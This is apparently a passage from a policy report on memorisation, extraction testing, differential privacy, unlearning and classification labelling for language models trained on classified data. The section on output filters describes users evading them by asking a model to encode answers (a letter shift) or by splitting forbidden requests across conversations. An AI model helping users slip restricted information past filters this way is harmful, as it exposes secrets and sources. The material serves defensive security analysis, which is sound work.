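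Suppose the ministry invents 200 test codes, each with a made-up name and a random six-digit number. It adds 50 of them to the repair records once, 50 five times, 50 twenty times and 50 fifty times. After training, it gives the model the words that introduce each number and ranks all one million possible numbers by how likely the model considers them. The standard measure, exposure, compares the number of candidates with the rank of the true number:

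exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the marker)

With a million candidates, the first term is 19.9. The ministry might get these results:

| Copies of each marker | Median rank of the true number | Exposure, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410,000 | 19.9 − 18.6 = 1.3 |
| 5 | 31,000 | 19.9 − 14.9 = 5.0 |
| 20 | 60 | 19.9 − 5.9 = 14.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 19.9 − 0 = 19.9 |

A number absent from the training data will typically rank around the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit, so the markers that appeared once score close to chance. At twenty copies, someone who could check guesses would typically find the number within 60 tries, instead of about half a million. At fifty copies, the model usually ranks the right number first. The ministry should therefore closely examine any real part number or temperature that appears twenty times or more.

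An exposure score means little without the number of possible candidates for the planted text. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, planted phrases of seven random words, 30 times each, in collections of recipes and film reviews. After ordinary fine-tuning, the median scores were 14.5 bits for the recipes and 28.0 for the reviews. At 28 bits, only about one possible phrase in 270 million was more probable under the model than the planted one. But if the words came from a list of 10,000, there were 10²⁸ possible phrases, or about 93 bits, so an enormous number would still rank ahead of the planted one. An eight-digit number has fewer than 27 bits in total, so much less memorisation would reveal it.

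Exposure also doesn't identify exactly which items a model will reproduce. In the tests by Noor and colleagues, it scored 0.69 at predicting them, better than the membership measure but far from reliable. The ministry should therefore also prompt the model to complete each marker and count how often it succeeds.

Random numbers only test whether the model repeats exact text. To test for paraphrase, the ministry could invent facts, such as a depot that cured a vibration by shortening a bracket, and describe each one differently in several records. It would then ask the model about the repair in new words and have an engineer judge whether the answer reveals the invented fact. It should also ask a model trained without those records the same questions, in case any engineer would suggest the invented repair. The ministry should use a trial copy of the model for this test, because a mechanic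 who used the real one might believe the invented repair.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers put 3,000 random questions to a model and find no leak. If each question has a probability *p* of producing one, the chance of 3,000 clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest leak rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

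(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1 per cent

The true leak rate may be zero, but the test can't rule out 0.1 per cent. If staff send the model a million queries a year, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 1,000 leaks. With 30,000 clean answers, the upper limit falls to about 100 leaks a year. Lowering it to one would take about three million clean answers.

Even this limit holds only if the testers recognise every leak. If they miss half, perhaps because the answers paraphrase the files, the limit doubles. The questions must also be independent and resemble what users will ask. If the 3,000 questions are really 30 questions in 100 wordings each, they could provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would leave a limit of about 10 per cent. The result also does not cover leaks by other routes, such as the updates that partners exchange in joint training or the numerical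 indexes that search systems build from documents.

Noor and colleagues found no leaks in 9,600 attempts on models they had fine-tuned with differential privacy. If all the attempts are treated as independent trials, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 0.03 per cent. But the attempts covered the same 800 items in each of 12 training runs, and if only the items count as independent, the limit is nearer 0.4 per cent. The researchers warn that the result doesn't show extraction to be impossible, since stronger attacks or more attempts might succeed.

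A determined user asks targeted questions. An officer who already knows that a source visited Vienna in March will ask about Vienna and March, then use each answer to choose the next question. The 0.1 per cent limit gives some indication of the risk of accidental leaks to ordinary staff, but almost none of the risk from a spy among them. The agency should also give skilled testers the background knowledge that an insider would have, let them work for a fixed time, and record both their effort and what they found.

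Unlike an outside attacker, the builder has access to the weights, so it can calculate the probability of a particular answer directly, as Cooper and colleagues did, instead of waiting for the answer to appear. Suppose a question has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a source's name. Someone who asked it 3,000 times would have about a 94 per cent chance of never seeing the name, but a single calculation would reveal the risk. The agency would still have to think of the question, and of the different ways an answer could identify the source.

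## Reducing what a model memorises and cleaning up after a spill

When tests on a trial model reveal a leak, the builder can change the training data or the training method and train again. It makes sense to start with the data, because changes to it are usually easier to make and check.

### Leaving files out

The surest way to stop a model memorising a file is to leave the file out of the training data, although the model may still learn the same secret from another file that repeats or implies it. Leaving a file out also removes its useful knowledge, so the builder should find out which files carry the most risk before removing any.

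A classifier may be able to identify in advance which passages a model will memorise. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), classifiers that used every available clue scored between 0.93 and 0.999 at predicting which passages three small models would memorise, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. For two of the models, a passage's wording and number of copies predicted memorisation better than measurements taken from the model itself, at least on Enron emails and chatbot conversations. The builder can collect both clues without training anything. But the classifier needs examples of memorised passages, which probably means at least one trial run on similar files.

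### Removing duplicates

Models are much more likely to leak text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. They compared two models with 1.5 billion weights, one trained on ordinary web text and the other on the same text without exact duplicates of 50 tokens or more. The second reproduced about a twentieth as much training text.

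The benefit of removing duplicates looks smaller in another test of models from the same family. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that removing exact duplicates cut the share memorised from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. Kandpal and colleagues let the models write freely, whereas this test gave them the start of each passage, which is closer to what an insider who already has part of a file could do. Removing duplicates made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, possibly because the software missed slightly altered copies.

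Altered copies of a passage increase memorisation almost as much as exact copies do. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers planted ten copies of a passage and changed four tokens in each. Their test for whether the model had trained on the passage scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for identical copies. Ordinary software can miss altered copies because the changes leave no matching stretch of text long enough for it to recognise. The agency's reports are likely to have the same problem because they contain quoted and lightly edited text from one another, so the builder should also search for near-copies.

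Removing duplicates from general text reduces memorisation without making models less capable, and can even improve them, according to the research that *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) reviews. In repair records, however, repetition shows how common a fault is. If the ministry deletes 39 of 40 nearly identical reports of a leaking seal, the model may treat a common fault as a rare one. Removing duplicate text also leaves repeated facts in place when mechanics describe them in different words.

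### Redacting names and figures

Redaction removes the sensitive detail and keeps the rest of the record. If the builder deletes every instance of a serial number, the model can't memorise it. But redaction doesn't remove facts that a reader could infer from the surrounding text. After researchers redacted Reddit users' comments, GPT-4 still inferred the locations of more than half of the users.

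The builder also has to find text related to the sensitive item. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) examined 177 cases in which further fine-tuning led a model to reproduce an email address, although the new data did not contain that exact address. When the researchers removed text containing the names in those addresses from the new data and repeated the training, the models reproduced only 10 of the 177. An agency that deletes a source's email address but leaves the source's name in other reports may therefore still risk the model reproducing the address.

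Replacing a name with the same codename everywhere preserves the links between reports, which may be enough to identify the person. Using a new codename each time breaks those links, but the model can no longer learn that one source was right about five separate events. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* proposes a related method that masks personal details at random, so the model sees fewer repeats while the builder keeps every record. The builder can also replace exact figures with ranges. For example, a mechanic may need to know that a coating fails when it overheats, but not the exact temperature at which the manufacturer applies it.

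### Training on synthetic substitutes

The builder can also train one model on the real files, have it write artificial records, and train the final model only on those. The artificial records might describe plausible engine faults on helicopters that don't exist.

Using synthetic records gives no assurance by itself, because the model that generates them can copy real records into its output. The protection is stronger if the builder trains that model with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on the influence of any one record. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states the post-processing rule that no calculation on a differentially private result can weaken its guarantee unless the calculation uses the original data again. The synthetic records, and any model trained only on them, therefore have the same guarantee as the model that generated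 them.

Differential privacy makes the text a model writes less accurate. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then had it write articles from titles on AI topics, most of them too recent for the original model to have learned about. With ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7 per cent of the model's claims were correct. With differential privacy at an epsilon of 8 (a lower epsilon is stricter), 31.6 per cent were correct, no better than the 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning. A synthetic repair record could therefore pair a real fault with the wrong cause, and the final model trained on it would learn the error.

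Good synthetic data also preserves overall patterns, including secret ones such as the share of helicopters that are grounded.

### Training with differential privacy

Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let *M* be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models:

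Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

If ε is small, training with the record and training without it produce almost the same range of models, so nobody can learn much about the record from the resulting model. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. No extraction test can offer this guarantee, which holds whatever else an adversary knows and even if the adversary has the weights.

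Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the standard way to train neural networks under this limit. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It picks a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient *g* for each one, meaning the change to the weights that the record calls for.
2. It shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a fixed length *C*, so that no record can have more than a set influence: *g*(clipped) = *g* ÷ max(1, ‖*g*‖ ÷ *C*). If *C* is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.4 stays the same.
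3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the batch size.
4. It updates the weights with the noisy average and records how much privacy the step used.

A program called a privacy accountant combines the privacy loss from every training step into one epsilon. Better accounting can lower this number without changing the training. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, training took 10,000 steps that each used 1 per cent of the data. The best earlier method gave an epsilon of 9.34, and theirs gave 1.26. When a supplier quotes an epsilon, the buyer should therefore ask for the accounting method as well as δ and the definition of a record.

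Computing the separate gradients slows training, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, calls it the slowest part of the process. The noise matters less in a large batch because the software spreads it over more records. An agency with 10,000 reports can't form a batch of half a million, so it must accept more noise per report or a weaker privacy guarantee.

### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is the best-known language model pretrained with differential privacy throughout. It has one billion weights. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model on 2,048 specialised chips, with about 518,000 sequences in a typical batch.

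Google's researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some passages.

VaultGemma is much weaker than ordinary models of its size. It correctly answered 11.2 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0 per cent for the 2019 model GPT-2. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 39.1 per cent, below GPT-2's 47.9. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Ramesh and colleagues made a closer comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which had the same mix of training data but twice as many weights. On recent science topics, 50.3 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's claims were correct, against 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's. GPT-2 scored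 39.1 per cent, although its training ended before the articles on those topics were written.

Google does not appear to have released a larger successor. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) finds that, for a given amount of computing power, the best size for a private model is typically at least ten times smaller than for an ordinary one, which helps to explain why a larger successor would be difficult. Google has since turned to fine-tuning. In a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues presented tools for companies to fine-tune models privately on their own data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the same approach to a model that completes programmers' code.

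Private fine-tuning usually does less damage than private pretraining because the model already has general knowledge. A builder should still test whether the model learned the new facts. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately fine-tuned models often did better on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, while making more false claims.

### When a secret appears in many records

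The guarantee covers one record, but a secret often appears in many. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD...*, gives the general rule for extending it. If a procedure is (ε, δ)-private for one record, then for *k* records it is:

(*k*ε, *k* · *e*^(*k*ε) · δ)-private

Applied to VaultGemma's figures, the rule gives these results:

| Sequences that contain the secret | ε | Most the odds can rise, apart from δ | δ |
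|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 0.00000000011 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times | 0.000012 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times | 0.53 |

Suppose a foreign intelligence service thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an agency trained its model on reports from a particular official. If everything from that official is in one sequence, then, leaving δ aside, studying the model can raise the service's estimate to no more than about 7 in 1,000. If the material is spread across ten sequences, the bound allows near certainty, and a δ of 0.53 means that even this bound could fail more than half the time. The guarantee then offers no practical protection.

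Ganesh offers a more exact calculation for this kind of training. In his examples, ε grew roughly in line with the number of records while δ stayed fixed. His calculation would probably remove the alarming δ in the last row, but it would not bring ε below about 20.

Ten sequences is a low number for restricted files, because a 5,000-token report fills about five, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in their blog post *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

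A weak privacy guarantee doesn't mean that the secret will leak, because the noise added during training can block far more than the guarantee proves. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without private training, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an epsilon of 13 or lower, it failed to learn even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. But this was a tiny experiment with five facts at each frequency, and VaultGemma's huge batches allow it to learn common facts. Few useful repair facts will appear 900 times, so a privately trained model may not learn them either. Private training suppresses rare information whether or not it is secret, and a secret may be more common than the knowledge the builder wants to teach.

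The builder can instead treat all the files about one source as a single record and clip their combined gradient. Sinha and McKenna recommend a similar approach, grouping by user, when the data clearly belongs to separate users. An epsilon of 2 would then cover everything about the source. But someone has to find every file that mentions the source, including those that don't use the source's name, and a report about three sources belongs in three groups. The model will also learn very little of what only one source reported, which may defeat the agency's purpose in training it.

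### Responding to a spill

Suppose the agency discovers in June that its training set included a compartmented report that someone had wrongly marked Secret. Officers have used the model since January.

The agency should first block access to the model and keep its logs, so that investigators can see who might have received the information. It should then list everything derived from the model, including saved copies, compressed versions, synthetic records and other models trained on its answers. Until the agency has dealt with the report's influence, it should protect all of these as it would the report.

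Retraining from weights that were not trained on the report removes its influence completely, provided the agency also removes other files quoting the report from the training data. This may take only hours or days for an adapter fine-tuned on 10,000 reports, but could mean repeating months of work for a large pretrained model.

Returning to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, can save some of that work. The checkpoint must date from before the software first used the report, so the agency needs a log of which files it used at each step. If training made three passes through the files in random order, the report would on average first appear halfway through the first pass, and a checkpoint from just before then would preserve about a sixth of the work. If ten files contained the spilled text, the first would on average appear about an eleventh of the way through that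 pass, and the checkpoint would preserve only about 3 per cent.

A builder can prepare for spills by dividing the data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If a spilled report is in one of 20 shards, the agency has to retrain only one model. Ten copies scattered at random would affect eight shards on average, so it helps to keep related files in the same shard. Each model also learns from much less data, which usually makes its answers worse. A similar approach is to train separate modules that an agency can remove.

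### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning tries to remove information by adjusting the existing weights. In the simplest method, the software reverses the usual training step on the spilled text *d*, making the model worse at predicting it:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + η · ∇*L*(*w*(old), *d*)

Further training on other files helps preserve the model's general ability. This takes much less computation than retraining, and the model may stop answering questions about the report. But the information can still be present in its internal activity, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which rephrasing or translating a question recovered it.

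Further training can restore much more. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that Deeb and Roger devised in 2024. The tester makes a model unlearn a set of facts, then retrains it on some of them and checks whether the others return. With leading unlearning methods, more than 88 per cent of the knowledge came back. The model must have retained it, since the retraining left out the facts being checked.

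Unlearned content can return without anyone attacking the model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that fine-tuning on unrelated material also weakened unlearning, though less than retraining on related material did. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* traces the problem largely to syntax, so new text with a similar sentence structure may revive the old content. If an agency's reports all follow one template, its next routine update to the model could therefore bring the spilled report back.

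Compression causes a similar failure. Engineers often round a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper computers. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability. They reported that the models retained 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge on average before rounding, and 83 per cent after rounding to four bits. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can give many weights the same values they would have had without unlearning.

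Researchers have responded with unlearning methods designed to withstand later training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* attributes the weakness to which parts of a model's internal representations are changed by unlearning, and proposes a method that targets the minor parts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method resists relearning better than three common methods, but less well than a model retrained without the data. *Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026) applies the same later update to the unlearned model and a frozen reference copy during unlearning, and trains the two to agree on the material the model should keep. The aim is a model that can learn new tasks without recovering the unlearned material.

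Unlearning methods make information harder to recover from a model, which may be enough for some commercial data. But researchers can't confirm that a source's name is gone, because they can test only the attacks they think of. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) describes a statistical test for whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. Such a test can expose a failure, but finding no difference doesn't prove that the unlearning worked. For classified information, unlearning is therefore best used as a temporary precaution while the agency retrains the model. The agency must also lock away the old version, since comparing it with the new one could help someone work out what was removed.

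### Why output filters can't serve as proof

An output filter checks each answer and blocks those that appear to contain restricted information. It can greatly reduce accidental leaks. If a model would leak 1,000 times a year and a filter catches 95 per cent of the leaks, 50 remain. But a determined user can search for questions that get restricted information past the filter.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) explains why a better filter doesn't solve the problem. A user can ask the model to disguise its answer, for example by moving each letter three places along the alphabet, so that "Vienna" becomes "Ylhqqd". A filter can learn to catch that disguise, but there are countless others. The paper proves that if a model can apply any reversible disguise, and the filter can't tell which ones the user can undo, any output might be a forbidden answer in disguise. A filter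 that must block every forbidden answer would then have to block everything. Real models can't apply every disguise reliably, but being able to run code brings them closer.

A user can also split a forbidden request into harmless parts. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which a user could assemble from ordinary functions requested in separate conversations. An officer could similarly ask which cities a source visited, which meetings took place there and who attended them. The answers might each pass the filter but together identify the source.

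The filter can itself leak information. If an officer asks whether each of five officials works for the agency, and the filter blocks only one answer, the block may reveal that this official does. A filter that recognises sources' names also needs a list of those names or a model trained on them, which the agency then has to protect.

Limiting the model to a fixed list of approved answers gives much stronger control but makes the model less useful. If the ministry let its model choose from 200 approved diagnoses, each choice could still carry up to 7.6 bits of information, so a user who got the model to encode a six-digit number could recover it from three answers. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring. An agency that follows this advice should decide who may use a model by considering what the model could reveal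 with the filter switched off.

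## Deciding the classification of the training set and the model

Once the builder has tested a model and reduced what it leaks, someone has to label it so that staff know who may use it and where they may keep it. The builder can work out the training set's label almost mechanically, but labelling the model takes judgement, and no public US rule settles what its label should be.

### How labels combine

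Analysts constantly write reports from several sources, so the intelligence agencies already have rules for combining labels. The 2016 edition of ODNI's markings manual calls the process "roll-up", because the author builds the marking for a whole document from the markings on its paragraphs. The same method works for a training set. For two sets of files *A* and *B*:

- level = the higher of level(*A*) and level(*B*)
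- compartments = compartments(*A*) ∪ compartments(*B*)
- permitted countries = countries(*A*) ∩ countries(*B*)
- owners' conditions = conditions(*A*) ∪ conditions(*B*)

Suppose the intelligence agency has a batch of Secret reports it may release to Australia, Canada and the UK, and a batch of Top Secret reports it may release to the UK and New Zealand. It then adds one Navy cable. PINE and OAK are invented compartments.

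| Files | Level | Compartments | Countries | Owners' conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | Secret | None | US, Australia, Canada, UK | None |
| Second batch | Top Secret | PINE | US, UK, New Zealand | CIA must consent |
| Both batches | Top Secret | PINE | US, UK | CIA must consent |
| Navy cable | Confidential | OAK | US only (NOFORN) | Navy must consent |
| Everything | Top Secret | PINE, OAK | US only | CIA and Navy must consent |

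Only the US and the UK are on both lists, so the two batches together may go only to them. Once the cable is added, the set can no longer be shared with the UK or with any British exchange officer who works alongside the Americans, even though the cable has the lowest classification level in the collection.

A file with no release marking can have the same effect. Under the ODNI manual, a document that mixes releasable paragraphs with paragraphs that have no release marking becomes NOFORN. Under an older Department of Defense manual, the document loses its list of countries and keeps only its classification level. One of that manual's sample memos seems to break this rule by keeping the list even though it contains a Secret paragraph with no release marking, so the same mistake is likely in real files.

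Software can also get the countries wrong. FVEY is a single code for the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A program that only looks for identical codes won't match FVEY with GBR, the code for the UK, and will wrongly exclude the British. The manual lets authors expand the group code into its members' codes before the comparison.

The combined set also stays classified for as long as the item in it with the longest classification period. If one report could reveal a human source, the whole set takes a marking with no fixed declassification date.

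Under these rules, adding a file can never widen the audience. The result is only a minimum, because the files may form a compilation that needs a higher level than any single file.

Owners' conditions on commercial data accumulate in the same way. If the defence ministry combines Alder's engine records, which only ministry staff may use, with Birch's unrestricted logs, Alder's restriction applies to the whole set. Sometimes the conditions conflict. If one owner requires deletion after five years and another requires the ministry to keep everything for ten, no label can satisfy both, and the ministry must leave out one owner's files or renegotiate.

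### Whether the model inherits that label

Many people assume that a model takes the classification of its training data. *Securing Sensitive AI*, from the contractor Everforth ECS, says without qualification that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification". The Canisius blog post goes further and treats a Secret model as Top Secret once its answer is found to contain Top Secret information.

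Two existing rules support inheritance by analogy. Under the eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, a USB stick or hard drive takes the highest classification of anything stored on it. The other rule covers databases whose output changes with each query. If the system cannot determine the correct marking for a result, the result takes the highest classification in the database by default. It must also carry a warning, and nobody may use it as a source for classifying another document. A language model closely resembles such a database because its answers vary with the question and training discards the paragraph markings.

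The case against a model inheriting its training data's classification draws on how officials mark documents. Derivative classification means marking new material that repeats or restates already classified information. An analyst who reads a Top Secret file but writes a paragraph using only a Secret one marks the paragraph Secret, because the marking depends on what the paragraph contains. On this view, a model that retains nothing from a Top Secret report needn't be Top Secret. The Obama administration's classification order also directs derivative classifiers to prepare products for release at the lowest possible level whenever practicable.

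The order also requires officials to choose the lower level when there is significant doubt about the right one. That doesn't support this side's argument, because the rule concerns doubt about how much harm a disclosure would cause, which officials have already decided for each training file, whereas the doubt about a model is whether it still contains the information.

Unlike the analyst, who knows which file she used for her paragraph, the builder of a model doesn't know which files it can reproduce. The argument therefore depends on the evidence about leakage, which counts against both positions in their simple forms.

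A model that inherits the highest classification in its training data will often be classified higher than its contents justify. In tests by Noor and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B reproduced none of the planted items that appeared only once in its training data. A very large model trained on one Top Secret report among millions of other documents may retain nothing useful from it. The inherited classification can also be too low, because models can combine scattered clues into a fact that no training file states. A model trained entirely on Secret files could therefore reveal something Top Secret.

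Classifying a model by what it reveals relies on tests that can miss a great deal. Thousands of answers without a leak can't rule out an occasional one, and GPT-4o reproduced long book passages after fine-tuning on other text that it had not reproduced before. The classification has to cover what someone could do with the weights, including fine-tuning them or analysing them directly, as well as the model's outputs in its normal configuration.

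A leakage test can justify raising a model's label, since one leaked Top Secret fact is enough to show that the model should be Top Secret. It can rarely justify lowering the label, because the test may have missed leaks. By default, the weights should inherit the combined label of their training set. An exception needs a justification other than a failure to find leaks. A differential privacy guarantee could provide one if it covered every file containing the secret. The case for an exception is also stronger for data that would do little harm if it leaked, such as routine fault logs, than for the names of agents.

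The answers can have a lower classification than the weights. An officer might ask a Top Secret model for the range of a radar and get a figure that also appears in an unclassified manual. If the database rule applies, she must treat the answer as Top Secret until she establishes its actual classification. To use the figure in her report, she has to find the manual and cite it. This takes time, but it also catches figures that the model made up.

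### Who may decide

The person who runs the training can usually apply the inherited label as a derivative classifier, which does not require the authority to classify information originally. Derivative classifiers must receive instruction in classification every two years and put their name or identifier on the marking. They also carry forward the existing markings and list their sources. For a model, this means keeping a list of every training file, and the list itself may need a high classification.

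Lowering the label is harder because only certain officials may downgrade information: the one who classified it, that person's successor or supervisor, or someone with written authority from the agency head or senior agency official. If the contents of a Top Secret report reached the weights, labelling the model Secret has the same effect as an unauthorised downgrade. A builder could argue that the contents never reached the weights, so the label downgrades nothing, but the builder may be wrong. A model trained on reports from six agencies may therefore need the agreement of at least six officials. The US also can't lower the protection of foreign material by itself, because the order requires protection at least equal to what the foreign government demands.

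A more orderly route is a classification guide, a document in which an official sets out in advance which information is classified and at what level. The official must approve the guide personally and in writing, and must have authority to classify at the highest level it contains. An entry could state the label for a model's weights, the training files that label is based on, and the topics on which staff may treat the model's answers as Secret. New associations that the guide doesn't cover still go to an official with original classification authority.

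Contractors have less freedom because, under eCFR's *Classification*, the government customer makes the final decision on classification and a contractor may not downgrade material on its own. An AI company that thinks its model's label is too high can challenge it. If the customer sends no written answer within 60 days, the company can ask the agency that oversees its security for help, and after 120 days without a response it can appeal to an interagency panel. Meanwhile, it must protect the model at the higher of the current and proposed levels.

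A model is a file of numbers, which is hard to label in practice. Where staff cannot mark classified material directly, the rules require the originator to give holders written instructions for protecting it. The instructions for a model should identify the exact version, its full label and the person to contact about its answers. Copies saved during training need labels too. The closest existing rule covers working papers, which staff must date and mark with the highest classification of their contents from the start. Working papers need the full markings of a finished document if staff keep them for more than 180 days or send them outside the originating office.

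### The guide that the Pentagon planned

The Pentagon set out to write a classification guide for large language models. In August 2023 it created Task Force Lima, within its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), to study generative AI. In February 2024 the task force's commander, Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, said he had to have the guide done "in order to claim 'mission complete,'" according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*.

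Lugo's main concern was that a model could combine unclassified material, such as maintenance manuals and scattered details of operations, into something classified. Lugo also pointed out that a model's answer might look secret but be false. Whoever labels the answer may then need access to the real secret to confirm that it is false. Lima officials were also helping an interagency team write guidelines for the whole government.

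The public record doesn't show that either group finished. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), published that December, recommended closing the task force and did not mention a completed guide. Although an answer had been due in 18 months, the summary called for continued research into "DoD-unique classification and security concerns", including classification by aggregation. It gave CDAO the lead, with support from the department's chief information officer and its intelligence and security office.

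Later guidance has addressed related questions. In January 2025 the Department of Defense reissued its manual on writing classification guides, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide*. ISOO's notice of March 2026 governs which AI systems may receive classified information, but not how to classify a system after it has been trained on that information. An agency that trains a model today therefore has to decide the model's classification itself.

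### Automated labelling

All of this assumes the labels on the training files are correct. Defense One's *The Pentagon Wants to Automate Some Classification Decisions* (2018) describes a Pentagon request for a tool that would suggest a document's classification level, decide who could open it, and redact it for readers entitled to see only part of it.

The current effort is the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the Air Force developed. According to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*, the service asked companies on 28 August 2026 for help with a system to manage classification rules and guidance from start to finish, and gave them a week to reply. The stated purpose was to share data faster for joint operations.

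On 5 October the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the small-scale pilot and put the Air Force's top civilian official in charge. Lawrence reported that Feinberg, in his memo, blamed existing procedures for wrong classifications and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". Hundreds of officials have the authority to make original classification decisions. If the pilot succeeds and ACME becomes the single reference for those decisions, a model builder could check a file's marking against the decision behind it. But an error in one entry could then spread to every file that relies on it and every model trained on those files.

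The Pentagon did not immediately tell reporters which AI models the pilot would use, and the published accounts of ACME give no accuracy figures. Josh Wallin, the think-tank researcher who warned of faster misclassification, also questioned how short the pilot seemed and worried that quicker sharing could expose secrets through allies with weaker cybersecurity. But Wallin agreed that over-classification is a problem, and thought most information was not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much.

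In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton tested several methods of sorting declassified US government documents by classification level. The best was DeBERTa, a language model suited to sorting text, which found just over 70 per cent of the Top Secret documents. Its macro F1 score, which averages performance across the levels and reflects both missed documents and false alarms, was 0.75 out of 1. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but found fewer of the rare Top Secret documents.

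The researchers caution that they had little training data and that scanning errors garbled some of the text. They also had to deal with classification stamps left in documents, which would let a model read the classification instead of judging the content. The human labels were also uncertain. A tool trained to imitate past officials will learn to over-classify as they did, and may still score well. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest building official classification guidance into the process instead. Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, wants language models to transform the guides, according to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*.

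Errors matter more in a training set than in a filing cabinet, because one file can determine the label of the whole set. Suppose ten Top Secret files are in a pile that should contain only Secret ones, and a tool recognises each with a probability of 70 per cent. If its errors are independent, the chance that it catches all ten is:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent

False alarms, by contrast, can make the combined label too high. If a tool wrongly marks one Secret file in a thousand as Top Secret, the chance that it makes no such mistake in 10,000 Secret files is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A builder who uses automated labels should therefore have people check every file that would raise the set's label and a sample of the rest.

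### The cost of labelling too high

A label that is too high also causes problems. Fewer people are allowed to use the model, the agency can share less with allies, and it may be unable to release the model to anyone outside. The Mack Institute points out that over-classification already slows the offices that approve intelligence sharing with allied countries. A model adds to their work because they can't remove a paragraph from it before sending it, as they can from a document.

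Current Pentagon policy makes the problem more pressing. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered its components to deliver catalogues of their data "across all classification levels" within 30 days, to open more data to AI. But if developers train one model on all the catalogued data, the model's combined label could bar almost everyone from using it.

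The builder can often avoid this by finding out which files impose each restriction. Suppose the agency checks a set of 10,000 reports and finds the following:

| Restriction on the whole set | Reports that impose it | Who could use the model without them |
|---|---|---|
| PINE compartment | 12 | Officers not admitted to PINE |
| NOFORN | 60 | British colleagues |
| Top Secret level | 2,300 | Officers with only a Secret clearance |

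The 12 and the 60 make up less than 1 per cent of the reports, and leaving them out opens the model to many more people. Leaving out the 2,300 might make the model useless. The agency gets no benefit unless it removes every report that imposes a given restriction, along with passages in other reports that quote them. It has to do this before training or else train again. If the NOFORN reports are essential, the agency can ask their originators whether some could be released to Britain.

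Setting a classification too high can cause leaks. CDAO's summary urged the Pentagon to expand its own secured chatbots so that staff would not enter sensitive information into commercial ones. An officer who isn't allowed to use her agency's good model because it is overclassified faces the same temptation to use a commercial one.

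## Moving data and models between security domains

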